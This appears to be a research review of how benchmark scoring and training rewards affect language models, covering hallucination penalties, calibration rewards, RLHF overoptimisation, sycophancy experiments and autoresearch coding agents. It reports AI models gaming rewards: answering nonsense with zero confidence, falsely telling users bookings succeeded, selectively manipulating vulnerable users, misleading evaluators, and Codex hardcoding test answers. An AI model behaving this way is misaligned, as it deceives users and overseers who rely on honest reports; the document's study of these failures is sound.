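| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |

Accuracy ranks o4-mini above GPT-5-mini, even though o4-mini gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. Deducting a tenth of a point per error would put GPT-5-mini ahead. When both models were instructed to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini became the more accurate of the two, at 21.8% against 20.2%. It answered almost every question, but fewer than one in ten of its extra answers were right, so it had mostly been right to abstain.

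The same paper tests whether scoring models on accuracy discourages developers from adopting a simple fix, in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Kalai and colleagues tried this fix on four leading models in February 2026.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with the fix | Score if errors cost 1 | Same score with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
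| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The fix reduced accuracy for all four models but raised every score that penalised errors, so a team that chose by accuracy would have rejected it each time.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for errors in each benchmark question, which they call an open rubric. A model could then guess when there is no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. With the penalty stated, the fix helped all four models at every penalty they tried, including zero. The zero-penalty result is less impressive because they changed the fix for that case so that the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained.

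### Does the scoring cause the guessing?

The incentive to guess can be shown with arithmetic, but its effect on real models is harder to establish. Running a benchmark doesn't change a model, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, says that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Evaluations can contribute only if developers use the scores to choose their data, methods and models. It is plausible that they do, but Kalai and colleagues did not measure this or train a model under the new scoring to see whether it hallucinated less.

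The argument is stronger when developers use the same scoring rule as a training reward. In reinforcement learning for mathematics and similar tasks, the usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so training directly reinforces guesses that happen to be correct.

In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) instead blames human raters, arguing that they prefer fluent, complete answers and mark down admissions of doubt, which teaches the model to sound sure. The essay offers thin evidence for this, although raters can find wrong answers persuasive. It relies partly on individual chats and on a study in which evaluators preferred a chatbot's medical answers to doctors'. The study didn't check accuracy separately, so it can't show that evaluators were rewarding confident errors. The two explanations are compatible, since a developer can train on raters' preferences and then select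 models by accuracy.

The proposed fix also faces objections. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely say how sure they want a model to be, so a test without a stated threshold is closer to ordinary use. A model that obeys a stated threshold may still choose a bad one when users don't state one. The right threshold also depends on the question, since inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity of a lift. And a penalty for errors doesn't by itself encourage the other things people do besides answering or refusing, such as hedging, leaving out a doubtful detail or asking what the question means.

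### How often models abstain

The February 2026 results imply that, with no instructions about scoring, Claude Opus 4.5 declined to answer about a third of the SimpleQA questions, GPT-5 about 7%, Grok 4 about 4% and Gemini 3 Pro about 1%. Gemini 3 Pro also answered far more questions correctly than the others, so it had less reason to abstain. But all four were overconfident when the stated penalty was 3 or 9 points. Without the fix, each scored below zero, so always answering "I don't know" would have scored higher.

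Their developers have since released newer versions. The website Live in the Future reports hallucination rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The rate is the share of a model's failures in which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. These second-hand figures deserve little weight, because the site derives impossible ratios from them, but they suggest that models still vary widely in how often they answer wrongly instead of declining.

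Some evaluations account for abstention. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 uses a "net score" that subtracts a point for each error, so answering raises a model's expected score only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. BBQ, a test for social bias, includes many questions to which "I don't know" is the correct answer. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, reports how closely models' confidence matches how often they are right, but its main measure is accuracy.

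### A reward for honest confidence

Instead of deciding when a model should stay silent, developers can train it to report how sure it is. A model is *well calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models to give an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1, with this reward:

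reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

Here *c* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The squared gap is the Brier score, which dates from a 1950 paper on checking forecasts. It is a *proper scoring rule*, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability.

If an answer has a chance *p* of being right, the model earns 1 − (1 − *q*)² with probability *p* and −*q*² with probability 1 − *p*. The average is:

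*p*[1 − (1 − *q*)²] − (1 − *p*)*q*² = 2*pq* − *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The last expression is largest when *q* equals *p*, so the model scores highest on average by reporting the true probability that its answer is right. Its average score is then *p*², which rises with *p*, so the model also gains by finding an answer that is more likely to be right. For example, an answer with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.36 on average if the model reports 60%, but only 0.20 if it reports either 100% or 20%.

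The reward still slightly favours guessing over not answering, provided the model reports its confidence honestly. A guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.04 on average when the model reports 20% confidence, and loses 0.6 on average when it claims certainty. The protection against a wrong guess is therefore the stated confidence, which helps only if someone reads it.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have good reason for doubt. They compared RLCR with the untrained model, the usual reward for correctness alone, and several methods of adding confidence estimates afterwards. The strongest of these add-on methods on HotpotQA was a second model trained to predict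 whether the first was right. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across ten bands of confidence, so 0.37 means a gap of 37 percentage points.

| Method | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other tests | Calibration error, six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
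| Correctness reward plus second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than a point and nearly eliminated the calibration error. In a separate run on mathematics, it reached 72.7% accuracy, against 72.9% for the correctness reward, and reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. The second model also reduced the error to 0.10, so RLCR's advantage over this stronger baseline is small, although RLCR needs only one model. The correctness reward is a weak baseline because it did not reward the model for its confidence estimates.

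Damani and colleagues say that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration. Their figures support this for unfamiliar tests, where calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46, but on HotpotQA it fell from 0.53 to 0.37. Training made the model right more often on HotpotQA, which brought its accuracy closer to its inflated confidence.

The gains could have come from the reward or from prompting the model to reason about its uncertainty. Prompting alone reduced the correctness-trained model's error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of just 0.09 even when told to skip that reasoning, so most of the gain came from the reward. But a gap of 21 points on unfamiliar tests is still large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

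### Confidence rewards that can be gamed

Adding confidence to the reward creates a new way to exploit it. If the reward were only the Brier part, −(*q* − *c*)², a model could get a perfect score by deliberately answering wrongly with 0% confidence. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking and work out which rewards prevent it. Roughly, a safe reward must be highest on average when the model reports its confidence honestly, and must never be lower on average for an answer that is more likely to be right.

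RLCR meets both conditions, but doubling its penalty breaks the second. With the reward *c* − 2(*q* − *c*)², an honest model earns *p*(2*p* − 1) on average, which is negative whenever *p* is below a half. On a question it has a 40% chance of getting right, it earns −0.08 on average by trying and 0 by writing nonsense with 0% confidence. A designer seeking better calibration might well double the penalty without noticing that it rewards nonsense over trying.

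Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller model from the same family, with these rewards. The accuracies below are for HotpotQA questions from which they had randomly removed two paragraphs.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| RLCR with double the penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier part only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

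When the penalty was doubled, the model lost about a sixth of its correct answers on easy questions and over half on hard ones, as the theory predicts. On DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, accuracy under the doubled penalty fell to almost zero at every difficulty level. But on BigMath, another mathematics set, accuracy hardly changed, even on hard problems that the model solved only a third of the time. Tan and colleagues do not establish when a model will find the loophole.

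A safe reward doesn't guarantee good training either. A hybrid of the Brier score and a logarithmic score meets all the conditions, but the model trained with it got 33% on easy DeepMath problems, against 53% with the correctness reward. The conditions describe the best possible policy, which training may not find.

Their theory also connects RLCR to the penalties for guessing. Suppose a model takes the *t*/(1 − *t*) test at a randomly chosen threshold and answers whenever its stated confidence is above *t*. Tan and colleagues prove that averaging the scores over thresholds always produces a safe reward. RLCR is the case in which each threshold's frequency is proportional to 1 − *t*, so low thresholds are more common than high ones. It therefore trains a model for many levels of risk at once, and the user can decide how much confidence is enough.

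What counts as hacking also depends on what people want. Some of the gaming models gave answers such as "Unknown" with 0% confidence. The evaluator marked these wrong, but when the evidence was missing, many users would prefer "Unknown" to a guess. Tan and colleagues say it is still unsettled whether a model should report that it lacks the information or offer a speculative answer with low confidence. A team has to choose between these behaviours before it can tell whether its reward has failed.

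### Training a model to agree with mistakes

Rewarding flattery might inflate confidence even more than rewarding correctness can. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, tested this on Qwen3-8B, another small open model. The reward was 1 point for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, 0.2 for hedging and −1 for contradicting it, plus up to 0.5 for words that expressed certainty. After 750 training steps, Sahoo measured calibration on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test.

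Calibration did not collapse, despite the paper's title. The calibration error was 0.103, compared with 0.097 for the original model and 0.099 for a version trained on correct answers to trivia questions. A difference this large from the original model would arise by chance about 38% of the time. Sahoo reports that the result is not statistically significant but still describes a consistent "directional" decline, which the results do not support.

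A follow-up test was no more conclusive. Sahoo used a separate set of questions to adjust each model's probabilities, a standard way to repair calibration. The sycophantic model's error fell to 0.042, slightly above the trivia-trained version's 0.037. Sahoo takes the difference as a sign of lasting damage, but the original model, which had no sycophancy training, ended with the highest error of the three, 0.060.

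The null result doesn't rule out an effect of sycophancy either. The training may have been too weak, since the model corrected the planted error in two of three sampled prompts before training began. The measure may also have missed a change, because Sahoo read confidence from the probabilities the model gave to options A to D, while the reward encouraged confident wording. A model could learn to sound certain without changing those probabilities much.

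### Well calibrated and still unhelpful

DeVilling describes the same gap between probabilities and wording. A model might have 70% confidence in each of 50 trivia answers and get 35 right, which is perfect calibration. If it states every answer as plain fact, readers can't tell that 15 are wrong. Developers therefore need to test the text users see as well as the model's probabilities.

Calibration is also a poor measure of whether a model can tell its good answers from its bad ones. A model that is right 62% of the time and reports 62% confidence in everything has no calibration error, but its confidence gives no clue to which answers are right. Damani and colleagues check for this by measuring how often a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one. On HotpotQA the figure was 69% for RLCR and 50%, the same as chance, for the correctness reward. RLCR's confidence estimates therefore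 carry some information, but a user who relied on them to pick out errors would often be misled.

A well-calibrated model can still produce many falsehoods. A model that was always wrong and always reported 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated, as Kalai and colleagues (2026) point out, and some users would ignore the warning.

A more basic problem is that a correct answer can fail to give the user what they need. Kalai and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobiles. Their definition of an error doesn't cover this case because nothing in the question or the answer reveals the mistake. Similarly, a support assistant could be 95% sure that its password-reset instructions are correct, and be right, while the customer is locked out because the company has suspended the account.

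Rewarding honest confidence in training can't fix this, because the model learns to estimate how likely the evaluator is to mark its answer correct. In the HotpotQA experiment, a correct answer was one that exactly matched a stored string, so the model learned to predict that match. Tan and colleagues warn that errors in marking may carry over into the confidence estimates. A goal such as helpfulness may have no answer key. If a company used customers' thumbs-up ratings as the key, a well-calibrated assistant would become very good at predicting approval, and could honestly report 90% confidence in a wrong answer that customers would probably like.

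## Experiments in which language models are optimised for engagement or approval

Developers train chatbots on people's approval, and researchers have run the same kind of training in the laboratory while also measuring other properties, such as whether the answers were true. Most later papers build on *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the chatbot is trained to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

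### How far a reward model can be pushed

Gao and colleagues needed far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The team trained smaller reward models on these labels and optimised a language model against each of them. They used the smaller model's score as the proxy and treated the gold model's score as the ground truth.

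The researchers measured how much optimisation had taken place by the distance between the optimised model and the starting model. For each answer the optimised model gave, they divided that model's probability of giving the answer by the starting model's probability, and took the logarithm. The average over many answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two models behave identically. The distance *d* is the square root of the KL divergence.

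They optimised in two ways. In best-of-*n*, the language model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks the highest scorer. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself changes. The gain in gold score, *R*, followed a different curve in each case:

best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

The constants *α* and *β* depend on the method and the reward model. Under best-of-*n*, the gain peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, it falls to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak.

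Best-of-*n* is hard to over-optimise because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of *n*. With invented values of *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25, the gain would peak at about 150 answers and fall to zero at about 24 million. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, since each step starts from the model that the previous step produced. The team chose the best-of-*n* curve using results with up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

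Gao and colleagues attributed the fall in the gold score mainly to answers unlike any the reward model had been trained on. Normally distributed noise alone would not have caused the fall. The gold score fell less with larger reward models. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that learn directly from preferences, without a separate reward model. A simple quadratic in *d* fitted about as well, so the fit is only weak evidence for the curve's exact formula.

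Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data, which Gao and colleagues had varied without finding a clean rule. They prove that if true quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, then

gain ≤ *σ*√(2 × the smaller of *K* and log(1 + 2*pM*))

where *K* is the limit on KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons and *p* is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Optimising beyond the point where *K* matches the data term can't raise the ceiling, and it risks exploiting the reward model's errors. In their experiments the best achievable gain grew roughly with √log *M* as *M* went from 600 to 300,000. By that rule alone, 500 times as much data buys only about 40% more gain.

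All three papers use a model in place of people. Gao and colleagues point out that their experiment leaves out the gap between the answers labellers choose and what they actually want. Even if a reward model predicted those choices perfectly, a chatbot trained on it would still be optimised for the labellers' approval.

### Training on users' ratings

Companies get thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from their users for free, which makes the ratings tempting to train on. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tried this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, already safety-trained open model. Other language models played the users. In each round, the model talked to these simulated users, who rated the conversations, and the researchers trained it on the best- and worst-rated ones. They repeated this until satisfaction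 stopped rising.

In one setting, the user wanted to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through, or to talk them out of the trip. In therapy-style conversations, it learned to encourage drug use, violence or theft when the user wanted to hear that. On political questions, it learned to agree strongly with even the most extreme views. The starting model had almost never lied or encouraged harmful acts in these ways, and the change took only a few rounds of training.

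The basic result is unsurprising, because Williams and colleagues had prompted the simulated users to reward this behaviour, and they themselves call one of their four settings unrealistic. A more worrying result came from a version of the therapy setting in which only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else proper advice. It also did this when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

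Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training, and in the 2% case they found no difference from the original model. The model's written reasoning gave no clear warning either, since the model nearly always justified the harmful reply as good for the user.

### Convincing evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could fool paid evaluators, rather than users, on tasks that have a right answer. One model, based on Llama-2-7B, answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers. Another, based on Deepseek-Coder-7B, wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer about a story and ten to judge each program. The question-answering rewards came from two different reward models, and the programming rewards came from passing the two easiest tests.

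| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. After training, the story model made up more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Evaluators also became more likely to accept its wrong answers with complete confidence. The programs became harder to read, and faulty ones could pass every test an evaluator wrote.

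Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, who had also co-led the study of user ratings, describe a later check of the code that undermines this result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but the code cut them to fewer than 500 during training. In about 87% of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the story at all, so a model trained this way could only learn to sound right.

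The three then repeated the training for the general reward model with full stories, a newer Llama model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories short again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study, and they retrained only one of the three versions. The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

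The original paper is therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, in which developers try to give the model what it needs to answer. It is better evidence about the narrower case where neither the model nor its evaluator can tell good work from bad. A team that asks for "quality" without defining it may be in that position.

### Competing for customers, votes and attention

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimised two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, directly for engagement, sales and votes. The models wrote social media posts, product pitches and campaign statements about real news stories, products and candidates. An audience of 20 characters, all played by GPT-4o-mini, read two versions and picked one. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning versions and, in the method shown below, also trained them to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o checked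 the results for harmful content.

| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | Harm | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

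The paper's headline figures for sales and elections pair the gain from one training run with the harm from another, so the table keeps each run's figures together. It also gives absolute rates, because the relative ones can mislead. The "14.0% rise in deceptive marketing" amounts to about three more deceptive pitches in a test of 1,024. Disinformation in Qwen's posts rose much more, from about 17 posts to 49. In one example, the source article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model's post gave the number as 80. The models had been instructed to stay truthful.

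El and Zou describe a trade-off between competitive success and honesty, and most of their results fit this description. But after training, Llama's posts won more often while containing less disinformation, and Qwen's sales pitches became less honest while barely becoming more successful. The study measures engagement only by which of two posts a simulated reader chooses, and doesn't include clicks, replies or return visits.

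One result was also tested on people, who were asked which description would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), almost the same as the simulated figure. The simulated customers therefore predicted people's average preference well, at least for this task. Participants did not actually buy anything, and the test did not measure whether the pitches had misled them.

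### Flattering advice and its effect on people

Experiments on sycophancy measure the harm more directly. They test what people approve of and how the same conversation affects their judgement, without training a model on approval. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two such experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants read about a conflict in which Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, followed by an AI reply that either sided with the writer or did not. In the other, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The table shows how much higher or lower scores were with the sycophantic version, on scales from 1 to 7.

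| Participants' answers | Conflict they read about | Their own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| I was in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| I would try to repair things | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| The response was good | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| I would use this AI again | +0.83 | +0.61 |

A company that chose between the two versions by ratings or by whether users intended to return would pick the sycophantic one. Its users would not have noticed the problem, since they called the sycophantic AI "objective" or "fair" about as often as the other version.

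The live chats, however, compared an AI that always agreed with one that always objected, under instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Each table entry is the gap between the two, so some of it may come from the objections, and without a neutral version there is no way to tell how much. The live experiment also used ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have been in the right. It recorded what people intended to do, not whether they apologised.

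The expanded version of the study, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published in *Science*, covers three experiments with 2,405 people and reports the same harm to people's willingness to repair a conflict. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) supply the missing comparison in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*. They assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic AI, a challenging one, a neutral one or none at all, and those with an AI discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. A rating at the end of a chat would miss their main finding, which the title states, because the effect shows up in the user's dealings with other people.

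Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* that tests for social sycophancy count validation and positivity as warning signs, although both are also part of disagreeing respectfully. In their experiment, which compared responses with equivalent substance, people preferred the more receptive ones and expected users to be more likely to listen to them. If an assistant's ratings rise because it has learned to disagree politely, the higher ratings reflect a real improvement.

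Some users also want affirmation for its own sake. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examined Reddit discussions from the second half of 2025 and found that people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought it for emotional support. The posts can't show whether it helped them, and other users described becoming dependent on it. Whether a comforting answer counts as a failure depends on the team's goal.

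### Approval now, benefit later

In these experiments, the score is recorded before users learn the real outcome. Suppose a booking assistant handles 1,000 requests and 100 of the bookings fail. If users rate only the news they get, the assistant earns 900 thumbs up by reporting every failure and 1,000 by saying that every booking succeeded. The false reports raise the approval rate from 90% to 100%, but there are still only 900 tickets, and the other 100 people will find out at the airport, after their ratings have entered the training data.

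The other cases follow the same pattern. The story evaluators had to decide within three minutes. The simulated customers chose a pitch before any product could arrive, and Cheng and colleagues asked for ratings before the participant had spoken to the other person in the quarrel. Sometimes the benefit is never recorded, because no one asks other people affected, such as a friend who didn't get an apology.

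Confidence raises an answer's rating, and the rating doesn't fall if the answer later proves wrong. When the goal of being helpful is replaced by immediate ratings of helpfulness, falsely stating that a ticket is booked scores better than truthfully reporting an error.

Waiting longer before scoring helps only if the later score includes the benefit to the user. Williams and colleagues tried optimising over up to ten steps of conversation, but this did not increase the harm because training was too unstable. They expect better methods for optimising over many steps to make manipulation more effective, because a model with more time can do more to influence the person who rates it.

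### Simulated users and automated judges

Experiments with simulated users can show how an optimiser responds to a certain kind of feedback, but not how many real people give it. The finding about the 2% depends on such people existing, which is plausible, but the figure was an experimental setting and not an estimate of any population. Simulated users also have no lives outside the conversation, so they can't suffer harms such as missing a flight or losing a friend, and measuring the size of those harms requires data from real people.

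Automated judges are limited in a different way because they assess only text. GPT-4o can compare a pitch with a product description and flag an invented material, but it can't tell whether a buyer believed the claim. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a set of nine Google DeepMind studies with 10,101 people, measures how often a model uses manipulative techniques and, separately, how much people's beliefs or behaviour change compared with a control group.

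Automated judges are weakest on subtle cases, which are the ones likely to remain after careful optimisation. Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-4o could reliably distinguish explicit endorsement of a user's actions from explicit disapproval, but not implicit endorsement from neutrality. In the experiments on user ratings, automated judges could recognise open encouragement of drug use but often missed gentle steering away from a booking.

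### Attempts at a remedy

Gao and colleagues calculated the benefit of periodically collecting new human feedback and training a new reward model on it. Splitting the same total distance into *k* rounds would add *βd* log *k* to the gold score, if the constants stay the same in each round. Retraining corrects an outdated reward model, but it can't help when the feedback itself is the problem. In the booking experiment, the model received new ratings in every round and learned from them to lie.

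Williams and colleagues tried two other safeguards. Mixing in standard safety data did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up three-quarters of the training examples, but it raised the model's scores on safety tests, so a harmful model looked safer. They also used a second model to filter out harmful conversations before training, which reduced the harm in several settings. In the booking task, this stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to discourage people from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

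Warning users may not be enough either. A 2026 paper by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues states its result in its title, "Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence". It is cited in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026).

The largest improvement in any of these experiments came from fixing the evaluation. Accuracy rose by 23 points once the story model could read the whole story and the reward model could check answers against it, which made answering correctly a practical way to score well. The newer model may account for some of the gain, but it learned almost nothing when the stories were cut short. The fix was possible because the stories contained the answers. When someone asks an assistant whether to apologise to a friend, no such text exists, and the evaluator would have to find out later how the friendship went.

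## Coding agents left alone to raise a score

A coding agent is a language model that can write, run and revise programs, so it can work through an optimisation loop for hours unsupervised. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy popularised the idea in March 2026 with *autoresearch*, a small public project that gives an agent the code for training a small language model and lets it experiment overnight.

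The project has three important files. The first prepares the data and contains the evaluator, and the agent must not change it. The second contains the model and its training code, all of which the agent may rewrite. The third is a page of instructions, which a person edits. The agent changes the training code, trains a model for five minutes and reads the score. If the score has improved, it keeps the change. Otherwise it restores the previous version. It runs about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 a night.

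Some critics replied that Karpathy had rediscovered part of AutoML, the automated tuning that large AI companies have used for years. Fortune (2026) notes that AutoML systems tend to pick changes at random or by evolutionary methods, while an agent can read research papers and form hypotheses. An agent can also write any program, including one that raises the score in a way nobody intended.

### Why validation loss suits the loop

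Karpathy's score is validation bits per byte, which measures how well a model predicts text that it did not train on. Lower is better. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026), which builds on the project, gives the formula:

bits per byte = −Σ log₂ *p*(token) / Σ bytes in each token

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If a model gives a four-byte token a probability of 1/16, the token takes 4 bits to encode, or 1 bit per byte. An eight-byte token with a probability of 1/256 takes 8 bits, which is also 1 bit per byte. The agent can therefore change how the model divides text into tokens without changing what the score means.

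This proxy is unusually close to its goal, because the purpose of this stage of training is to predict text. A script can compute it in moments, with no rater to persuade. The logarithm also makes it a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score, so overstating confidence worsens the expected score.

The time limit makes runs comparable, since a large model and a small one get the same five minutes. It also narrows the goal to finding what Karpathy says is the best model for one machine in that time. A design that would win after a day's training can lose after five minutes. Early evidence on this point was encouraging, according to gu-log's *AI agent started tuning hyperparameters on its own*, a blog post about Karpathy's results. About 20 changes that an agent found on a small model also improved one twice as deep. Together they cut the time to reach the level of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model,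 from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

*AutoResearch-RL* goes further and states as a proposition that, with equal time and hardware, a better score reflects a genuine difference in capability. That is too strong, because scores also vary by chance. If 100 changes in a row made no real difference, the loop would still record about four improvements on average, because it keeps any score that beats the best so far. A commenter in simonpure's Hacker News thread pointed out that the last "kept improvement" in Karpathy's plot was a change of random seed from 42 to 137.

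Repeated scoring on the same text causes a related problem. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes it as the gap between a model's error on new data and its error on the validation sample. The gap can grow because each score gives the agent information about that sample, so it may tune its model to the sample instead of finding one that works on new data.

### Memorising the answers

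The danger is much greater when the evaluator uses a few hundred cases and the agent can find out the right answers. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) ran the loop on a real product, an app that checks how well people have memorised the Quran. The agent had to write a program that takes a speech-recognition transcript, identifies the verses in it and splits the text by verse. The program also had to reject recordings with no recitation.

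The data came from 258 recordings that users had sent to a Telegram bot, four of which contained no recitation. The score was the sum of the errors in identifying verses, assigning words to verses and rejecting non-recitation. Lower was better, and an empty program scored 2. Two agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, started from that empty program with the same instructions. Each had three runs of up to 30 experiments or one hour.

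In the first study, the agents were scored on the same recordings that they used to develop their programs.

| Run | Error | Experiments | Verse numbers in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 1 | 0.0875 | 13 | 0 |
| Claude Code 2 | 0.0852 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Code 3 | 0.0621 | 13 | 0 |
| Codex 1 | 0.0061 | 30 | 39 |
| Codex 2 | 0.0101 | 16 | 19 |
| Codex 3 | 0.0050 | 22 | 41 |

Codex had a mean error of 0.0071, less than a tenth of Claude Code's 0.0783. The last column explains much of this gap. Each verse in the data has a six-digit number, and Askarbekuly and colleagues counted how many of these numbers each final program contained. The count could include a few legitimate constants, but many of the numbers in Codex's programs were answers to individual recordings. One program had an entry that matched a single garbled transcript and returned its verse.

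Two recordings had inconsistent labels, so submitting the correct answers earned an error of about 0.008. Two of the Codex programs had lower errors, 0.006 and 0.005.

Memorising the answers would have been easy, because the test had no held-out recordings and each failure report printed the verses the program should have found. The instructions did not forbid using those verses. Claude Code still refused to write special cases, and it stopped when its progress levelled off, although neither choice would have raised its score.

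By experiment 13, all the Claude Code runs had stopped, and Codex's errors were between 0.026 and 0.044, about half of Claude Code's. More than half of the final gap in points was already there. Askarbekuly and colleagues say that Codex earned its decisive margin after that experiment, which is true of the ratio between the two scores. They also describe the memorising as a feature of the later experiments, so Codex seems to have had a better general method as well as the memorised answers, though the score could not show this.

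### The same task with held-out recordings

For the second study, the team changed four things. They set aside 107 recordings that the agents never saw, leaving 151 for them to work on. They removed the expected answers from the failure reports, told both agents about the held-out test, and isolated each run from the others. They had predicted in writing beforehand that Codex's results would hold up much less well on new recordings.

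| Run | Error on working set | Held-out error | Held-out error, verses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 1 | 0.044 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Claude Code 2 | 0.098 | 0.153 | 0.153 |
| Claude Code 3 | 0.066 | 0.131 | 0.131 |
| Codex 1 | 0.008 | 0.087 | 0.087 |
| Codex 2 | 0.045 | 0.588 | 0.088 |
| Codex 3 | 0.008 | 0.079 | 0.079 |

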